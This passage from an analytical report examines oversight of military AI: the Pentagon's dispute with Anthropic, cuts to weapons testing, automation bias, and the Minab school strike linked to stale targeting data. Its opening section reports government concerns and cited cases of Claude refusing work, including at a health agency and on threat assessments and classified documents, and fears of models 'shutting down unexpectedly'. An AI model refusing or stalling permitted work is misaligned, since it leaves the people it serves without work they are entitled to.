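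The Pentagon's best argument is about who decides, and when. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the arrangement would not have worked in combat, since a crew with a minute to respond to a missile would not have time to call Anthropic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael also wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war.

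That last fear has little support. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The limits in the contract were promises by the user that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A trained refusal, unlike a contract term, can make a model stop working during a battle. But outside the negotiations over limits, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The government did cite refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial model. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that supports the Pentagon's concern, says the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments and classified documents.

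Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August, writing that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's fear was hard to believe because, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law with a broader definition of risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on the company's actions rather than its motives, as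 ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge thought the majority had interpreted the word "manipulate" in the law too broadly.

The majority's concern makes more sense for future models than for one the Pentagon already has. Anthropic could train new restrictions into the next version, and a buyer that wants each version within 30 days has little time to find them. Careful testing before each release would reduce that risk without removing either limit, and would also catch accidental faults.

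Both rulings still stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Based on three earlier cases, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

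The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record, though contractors who buy the commercial version may face stricter terms.

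OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The exact wording may leave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's did. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". But if OpenAI's description is right, the dispute with Anthropic is harder to explain as one about limits alone, because the Pentagon can accept a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons and could have settled the dispute by negotiating wording and emergency exceptions.

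## Who is placed to find the faults, and what weakens them?

Testing helps only if the people who find a fault are free to report it. The contractor's engineers and the programme office know a weapon best, but a failed test costs them money or time. The armed services also have their own testers, who are outside the programme office but still depend on the service that wants the weapon. They "ultimately answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, puts it in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

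In 1983 Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a separate office that reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. By law it must approve the test plans and report the results for any programme expected to cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion to buy, according to Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat.

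The director can't cancel a weapon, so the office's influence comes mostly from what it publishes. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, calls the office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). The press covers its annual report, Congress reads it, and the services know this when they plan their tests. In fiscal 2024 the office approved 24 overall test strategies and plans and rejected one, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, says such plans go through many rounds of changes, which may explain why so few are rejected.

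### The Sergeant York gun

The new office's first big case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun the Army wanted for use against Soviet helicopters and low-flying jets. It had a tank chassis, a crew of three and twin guns aimed by radar and computer. The Army started the programme in February 1977 and planned to field the gun in about six and a half years. To save time, it told contractors to use proven parts, scheduled little testing before production and mostly left the contractors alone. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes 12 firm requirements and 43 others that contractors could trade away to cut costs. Ford Aerospace, which won the contract in 1981, gave up night vision. Hegseth's 2025 rule that most attributes "must remain tradable" takes much the same approach.

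The contract for the Sergeant York gun let the Army buy batches at fixed prices on set dates, whatever the tests had found. This kept costs under control, which was unusual for a weapon at the time, but it made officials reluctant to lose a good price by waiting. GAO told Congress in 1984 that a test begun in November 1981 had shown that the contractor, Ford, hadn't corrected earlier faults. The Army still ordered the first 50 guns in May 1982. It also cancelled a seven-month reliability test because the prototype wasn't good enough for its testers to use. Ford and the project manager then ran some reliability tests themselves, which independent Army testers normally do, according to GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*.

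Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger eventually put further purchases on hold and ordered $54 million of tests in battlefield conditions, Time reported. People argued about those tests too. Ford said the gun destroyed six of seven fast jets and all three helicopters. Representative Denny Smith replied that the targets in an Army video made far more than 18 passes, giving the gun many more chances than Ford's numbers implied. John Krings, the test office's new director, said the remote-controlled targets could neither manoeuvre nor hover as Soviet aircraft would. But he thought Ford's staff had almost no opportunity to tamper with the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985).

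The gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, and the Army concluded that it was significantly better than the weapon it would replace. Krings's office concluded from the operational tests that the gun was only marginally better than other available weapons, couldn't do its job and was out of action too often. Weinberger agreed with Krings's office and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of a planned 614. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985).

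The Sergeant York met 87% of its specifications, slightly above the figure in Hegseth's "85% solution". But the specifications it missed included some for detecting targets. Ford's warranty covered the specifications, which the Army checked under controlled conditions, but not performance in battle. A contractor could therefore honour the whole warranty and still deliver a gun that was useless in battle.

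Weinberger defended the rushed schedule, saying that finishing every test before production was "a luxury of time" the country didn't have. Rushing saved less time than the Army had hoped. By 1985, the Army expected the gun to enter service ten years after the program began, compared with an average of 12 years for seven other major Army weapons. GAO couldn't determine how much of the program's trouble came from the schedule and how much from the difficulty of the technology.

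The Sergeant York is better evidence about effectiveness than about safety, because a gun that misses helicopters has failed without causing an accident. But officials would have needed the same kind of realistic trial to discover that a gun fired at the wrong aircraft, and they had the same reasons to put it off. In June 1985 GAO reported that several other major weapons had gone into production with too little operational testing, including the radar-seeking HARM missile and the F/A-18 jet, which later needed expensive changes.

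Some popular stories about the gun may be unreliable. In the best-known one, it swung its barrels towards an audience of dignitaries, several of whom were hurt as they scrambled for cover. Defense Media Network puts Smith and other congressmen in the audience and places the event after failed tests against drones. Other accounts date it to February 1982, two years before the Army received its first production gun. Something like this may have happened, but the details vary too much to support any conclusion about the software. The story that the radar locked on to a latrine fan has slightly better support, because Ford officials reportedly asked the journalist who broke it to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead, which disputes the wording more than the event.

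Congress passed the law creating the test office in September 1983, when the Army was already buying the guns. The Pentagon had resisted the idea and then left the director's job vacant for many months. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that a quicker start could have exposed the gun's flaws before the Pentagon spent most of the money.

### The cuts of May 2025

In a memo dated 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The complaint about duplication has some basis, since each service has its own testers. Frank Kendall,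 a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but is "burdensome", and that cutting back its expanded scope might make some sense.

Several people familiar with the decision, speaking anonymously, gave Defense News another reason. The office had just decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile-defence project, and officials feared that oversight would slow the project and raise its cost. One said the office was told that Golden Dome "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". Hegseth may have had both reasons.

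GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. They had trouble getting test data for about two months because the contractor that managed the data had stopped work. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified programmes.

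Press reports give different figures for the cuts, mostly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 authorised civilian posts were filled. The Pentagon counted only 82 civilians in its announcement, perhaps because GAO included administrative staff. Breaking Defense also treats 173 as the number of programmes before the office removed 90. GAO's table shows 173 as the total for fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before, so 173 already reflects the 90 removals, which make up most of the drop. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it used different editions of a list that the office updates irregularly.

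| Figures | What they count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 94 to 46 | Civilian and military staff, before the memo and as ordered | Defense News |
| 126 to 30 | Authorised civilian posts, including empty ones, in May and June 2025 | Breaking Defense, citing GAO |
| 30 to 45 | Authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and January 2026 | GAO |
| 265 to 173 | Programmes under oversight in fiscal 2024 and 2025 | GAO |
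| 251 to 152 | Programmes under oversight before and after the cuts | POGO |

The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and, even with the shorter list and the restored posts, nearly four by early 2026. The posts came back unevenly. According to GAO's table, the cyber team had recovered nine of its ten, but the team for land warfare, which would presumably oversee a tank-hunting drone for the Army, had only five of 19. (The table's figures for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126, so they may leave some posts out.)

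The shorter list isn't entirely a result of the cuts. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office also drops programmes in ordinary years, and in fiscal 2024 it removed 26 and added 25.

The programmes that never reached the list may matter more for AI weapons. The services can buy new equipment through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) writes in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Cheap drones and targeting software can also fall below the cost at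 which the law requires oversight, although a weapon's price is a poor guide to how many people it could hurt by mistake.

GAO reported a greater risk that faults will reach troops unrecorded, but it did not report any weapon that had failed because of the cuts. Much of its evidence came from the office's own staff, who have an interest in the office being larger. Still, auditors can't easily find a fault that nobody has recorded, and a year is too short to judge the effects of the cuts because faults can take years to cause harm. Patriot crews shot down friendly jets about a decade after tests first showed the identification problem.

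Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon still proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, Responsible Statecraft reports.

### The power to waive a test

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy lists testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring. It set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary. The board can refer obstacles it can't remove to the deputy secretary. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports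 that Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks" and is "blowing up these barriers".

The board can't waive the law that requires operational testing of the largest programmes, but many of the rules for AI weapons aren't laws. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the board could apparently waive its testing requirements, although under the directive even the deputy secretary can't. It isn't clear whether the board or the directive would prevail. The Senate committee's plan to write the review process into law would prevent the board from waiving at least that process.

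The board belongs to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the directive's minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The under secretary is therefore responsible both for setting safety standards and for removing rules that slow projects down, but only the work of removing rules has a dedicated monthly meeting.

Some waivers would be harmless or even useful. If three offices each demand a security review of the same software, dropping two of the reviews loses little. A waiver is dangerous when the waived rule was the only thing that would have made someone fly the drone over farmland.

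### Testing a model that keeps changing

A larger test office would still have a problem with AI, because the 1983 law was written for weapons with a finished design. The director reports before full production, which made sense for a gun when a factory would take years to build all 614. But an army can copy a new AI model to all its drones in a day and replace it the next month.

Suppose the Army wants 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong object on fewer than one flight in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n flights without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers need enough flawless flights to push that chance down to 5%:

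**n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000**

At 100 flights a day, the testing takes a month, and a single mistake means the testers must fly more. If the supplier also replaces the model every month, the results are out of date by the time the testers finish.

Testers can take shortcuts, but each has a weakness. They can reuse old results if the new version behaves like the old one, but retraining may have broken something that used to work. They can fly 3,000 missions in a simulator overnight, but the X-62A's early flights showed that a real aircraft can behave differently. They can also repeat a fixed set of difficult cases for each version, but this stops being a useful test once the trainers start tuning the model to pass those cases.

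Frequent updates are still worth having because engineers also use them to deliver fixes. But someone has to keep testing for as long as the weapon is in use, which takes more staff over its life than one large trial before production. The older system wasn't well suited to this either. According to the Warren letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the policies covering most weapons spending largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that Congress has ordered senior Pentagon officials to form a committee whose work includes policy on evaluating AI.

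### Learning after an accident

An accident can reveal a fault that the tests missed if investigators look beyond the crew. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that a narrow definition of software failure encourages this mistake. If software fails only when it doesn't meet its written requirements, a confusing screen that meets them doesn't count as a failure, and the people who misread it get the blame.

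The choice of investigators also affects which faults are found. Officers who have operated similar equipment can judge what a crew should have noticed, but they are less likely to ask about a decision like RCA's rejection of Jaffe's indicator, made more than ten years before the Vincennes shootdown. Some reviews do look at design, as Crowe did after that shootdown and the British inquiry did after the loss of the Tornado. But finding out who chose those designs, and what they were trying to save, would have meant going through contracts and old correspondence.

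Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, but American law makes it hard to sue over weapons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any danger that it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives a company a reason to report dangers it has found, but not to look for them. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case.

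The protection has a reasonable purpose, because without it companies would charge more for military work or refuse it, and judges would have to second-guess decisions made in battle. But it leaves military inquiries as almost the only way to find out what went wrong, and the public often can't read them. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and by late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings on a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

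### Removing the test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's annual reports, none of them classified. Readers now officially need a Pentagon access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

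The argument has some force. One report might mention that a drone's camera struggles in fog, and another that its radio link is weak in valleys. Neither fact is very useful alone, but an enemy who combines them knows to move its tanks through valleys in fog. An analyst could always do this by hand, but AI makes it much easier to do for hundreds of weapons at once.

The argument is weaker for hiding old reports, which any competent intelligence service could have copied years ago. On 17 August the reports were also still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who had the addresses, and POGO has since published an archive of links to them. The change therefore did more to keep the reports from casual readers than from foreign governments.

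The removal also appears to break two laws, according to POGO. One lets the office classify a report but requires it to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time, and the other requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Officials also briefly took the reports off the website after the attacks of September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations. In 2026, defence officials also blocked the public release of GAO's yearly review of the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years.

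Restricting access to the reports weakens the office, because much of its influence came from the embarrassment of a bad report in the newspapers. The office can still find faults, and Congress and people with access cards can still read about them, but a programme manager who expects only a few officials to read about the tractors has less reason to delay the drone. The old reports already left some details to classified versions. For AI weapons, the office could likewise publish how often a drone attacked the wrong object in trials and keep secret the kind of camouflage that fooled it.

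## What leads users in combat to skip checks?

The people who use an AI weapon in combat have the last chance to catch a fault that testers missed. A drone operator can look at the picture again, and a headquarters officer can ask when anyone last confirmed what a building is for. Both checks take time, but commanders want to strike before the enemy can respond, need a steady supply of targets, and fear that a threat will kill their own troops while they check it.

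That fear is reasonable. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an undetected Iranian drone hit a command post in Kuwait and killed six US Army Reserve soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. People who expect an attack like this will fire on weaker evidence, as the Vincennes crew did. But the fear is a much better reason to shoot quickly at an approaching aircraft than to quickly bomb a building on a target list, because there is usually time to check the building again.

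### The minutes left for each target

The American military now plans many of its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed from the Pentagon's Maven project. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in March that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* includes a clip of his remarks.

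Assuming a 40-hour week, Sankar's figures come to between 52 and 104 hours of work per target in 2003 and about two and a half minutes in 2026. That is a reduction by a factor of at least 1,300, though Sankar was describing a product his company sells. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a more modest comparison, in which an Army corps using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as a 2003 targeting cell that needed more than 2,000.

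Savings like these needn't reduce safety if the software does the clerical work and leaves people the same time to check each target. Whether it does depends on how many targets commanders then ask for. If R reviewers each work H hours on N targets, the time for each target is:

**minutes per target = 60 × R × H / N**

Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day, and entering the details of each target takes five minutes:

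| Targets a day | Minutes per target | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 139 |
| 300 | 48 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

When the number of targets rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the time for checking each one falls almost fifteenfold. The headquarters would need 200 reviewers to give each of the 1,000 targets the original 144 minutes.

When reviews are hurried to handle more targets, the number of wrongful strikes can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose one record in 200 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a full review catches 90% of these errors, and a hurried review catches half. With 100 targets and full reviews, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.05. With 1,000 targets and hurried reviews, it is 2.5, which is 50 times as many for 10 times the targets.

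Reviewers also spend more time on some targets than on others. If they spend two hours on each of the 100 targets that most endanger their own troops, they have less than three minutes for each of the other 900, before subtracting the time it takes to enter details.

Demand for targets was very high in the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July the head of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. The number of targets struck is a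 proxy measure, and a commander can keep raising it without getting closer to winning. Ukraine ties rewards to a similar number by giving units points for confirmed hits.

### Do people trust the software too much?

Even people who have time to check a machine's output may not do so if they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a tendency to reject a machine's good advice.

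*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each one and could see only part of it. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

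People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be riskier than none, though people's background in AI explained very little of the variation in what they did. The advice was also often right, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

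In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the right answer, cadets gave up a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The rates were about 8% and 18% when counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for other differences.

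Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The 45% probably overstates people's distrust, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The number of trials is about what we would expect if the figure covered every easy round with AI advice.

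The cadets' results suggest that education can reduce automation bias. But the cadets took the test in safety, for a little course credit, and three years after the civilians did. Earlier research that the paper cites found that people make more of these errors when the software is almost always right, so improving a targeting system could make its users less alert.

The experiment covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. It could not measure how often people fail to act because the software gave no warning, which is the kind of error officials later described at Central Command.

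### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. Iranian state media said the attack killed 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

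Public evidence shows part of what happened. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. Video shows an American-made Tomahawk missile hitting the base on the day of the attack, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

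The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September. But in March, officials familiar with a military inquiry's preliminary findings said American forces had hit the school because of a "targeting error", using coordinates that were long out of date, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*.

Most of what is known about how the error went undetected comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on people involved in the inquiry. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes. One intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the school as early as 2019, but recorded them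 in a system that was not connected to the main database.

CNN reported in July that analysts had rushed to update thousands of records before the war and had not finished. They started with mobile targets and targets that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's report. They left fixed sites for later, and the record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old. This sequence made sense for protecting American troops, but it meant analysts were least likely to recheck a building that had become harmless.

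The Pentagon's target-development software contained warnings that records were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to sign off before such a target could go on the list. Three people familiar with the decision told CNN that senior commanders had approved targets despite these warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Cohen repeats this in a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

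If CNN's sources are right, the check existed, but the people who could override it were under pressure to produce the list. A warning is easier to dismiss when it appears on hundreds of records than when it appears on one in 100. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept that relying on outdated imagery was common. That would fit Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a risk because they have got away with it before. The commanders may have known that some of their information was bad without knowing that it concerned a school.

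More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Military lawyers also check targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same old classification would not have found the mistake. To find it, someone had to look at a recent picture. The commanders wanted to strike many sites at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Holding back the fixed sites that nobody had rechecked would have weakened that first strike, though how much is not public.

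### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April, and in the summer two dozen senators wrote to demand the findings. A US official told CNN that the delay came from the need to look further into failures going back years.

Central Command also did not order the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the imagery and other evidence from a strike. The US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information.

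One of Cohen's sources suspected another motive, that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. In 2025 the same kind of assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the director of the agency that produced it later lost his job. If the source is right, this motive made it harder for the military to learn from the strike.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab school strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

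### What part did Maven play?

Nobody has proved that AI contributed to the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

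Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts. They said the base had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades. Software that compares new and old satellite images might have spotted the school, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. This account is convincing about where the error began, because the record was wrong years before the war.

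The other accounts are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed warnings about old data, while the inquiry officials say staff expected Maven to warn them. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development software but not in Maven. Staff who saw no warning could then have assumed that someone else had checked the date, much as the AWACS crew and the fighter pilots over Iraq relied on each other in 1994.

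Maven may also have contributed without making any mistake about the school. Software that lists targets faster can make a first day with 1,000 targets look feasible, even if analysts still need just as long to find out what is inside each building.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". RCA gave much the same reason for leaving Jaffe's indicator out of Aegis.

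### The people who used to look for schools

The Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams mapped places where civilians were, such as schools, estimated how many people might be near a target and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. About 200 people once worked on this, according to ProPublica figures that Straight Arrow News cites.

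People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. Officials said the military had also decided not to involve the team in planning.

The review-time formula gives a rough idea of the cuts' effect. Ten people working 12-hour days for a week could have spent about 50 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent about five. Fifty minutes is long enough to find a school's website. The old team might still have missed the mistake, as did the lawyers and targeting officers who were supposed to verify the site.

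Hegseth has publicly argued that restrictions hold troops back and should be loosened. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised an end to "overbearing rules of engagement" and called for "maximum lethality". The Intercept reports that two days after the Minab strike, he said the war would have "no stupid rules of engagement". Neither remark was specifically about the civilian-harm teams, and the argument applies poorly to them. Commanders were already forbidden to attack schools, and an adviser who discovers that a building is a school only helps them follow that rule. A better argument for cutting the teams would be that they duplicated the work of targeting staff, although that work failed in Minab.

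### Lavender and Gospel

Two years earlier, during its war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings to attack and one called Lavender to search for suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They described constant pressure for more targets, and said a check of a sample had found that about 10% of those marked were not militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

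At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted.

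Outsiders can't determine how carefully analysts checked names without the military's records. The officers' accounts are detailed but anonymous, and the official denial describes what analysts were supposed to do, which may differ from what they did. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders' choice of threshold mattered more for safety than how long analysts spent on each name, so the analysts would be less to blame.

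### Did slower targeting do better?

People working slowly have also made terrible mistakes. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, Americans watched an aid worker's car by drone for about eight hours and still mistook him for a terrorist. According to research Sullivan cites, misidentification was a common cause of civilian harm before AI targeting tools were in use.

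Extra time therefore helps only if someone uses it to question what everyone believes. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster.

The opposite claim, that AI makes targeting more accurate, is also hard to test. Suppose a slow process handles 100 targets and gets one in 100 wrong, while a fast one gets one in 1,000 wrong but handles 13,000, roughly the number that American forces struck in the first month of the Iran war. The slow process makes one mistake and the fast one makes 13. Supporters and critics of AI could both be telling the truth, because the fast process is ten times as accurate but makes 13 times as many mistakes.

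No one can tell from the public figures which process had the lower error rate. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that the first days of the Iran war had far more targets than any recent American or Israeli campaign, many of them in heavily populated areas. It also cautioned that the number of targets alone can't predict civilian harm. By mid-March the Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 1,300 civilian deaths, while Central Command declined to give an estimate. Dividing deaths by strikes would not isolate the effect of AI, because Israel was bombing too and earlier wars involved different cities, weapons and enemies.

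A fair comparison would need data from many strikes on how old the intelligence was, how long people spent checking it and what the weapon hit. The first two could come from the military's computer records. Finding out what the weapon hit requires an investigation after the strike, and Central Command did not order the full assessment even for Minab.

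## How do the pressures differ in Ukraine, Russia and China?

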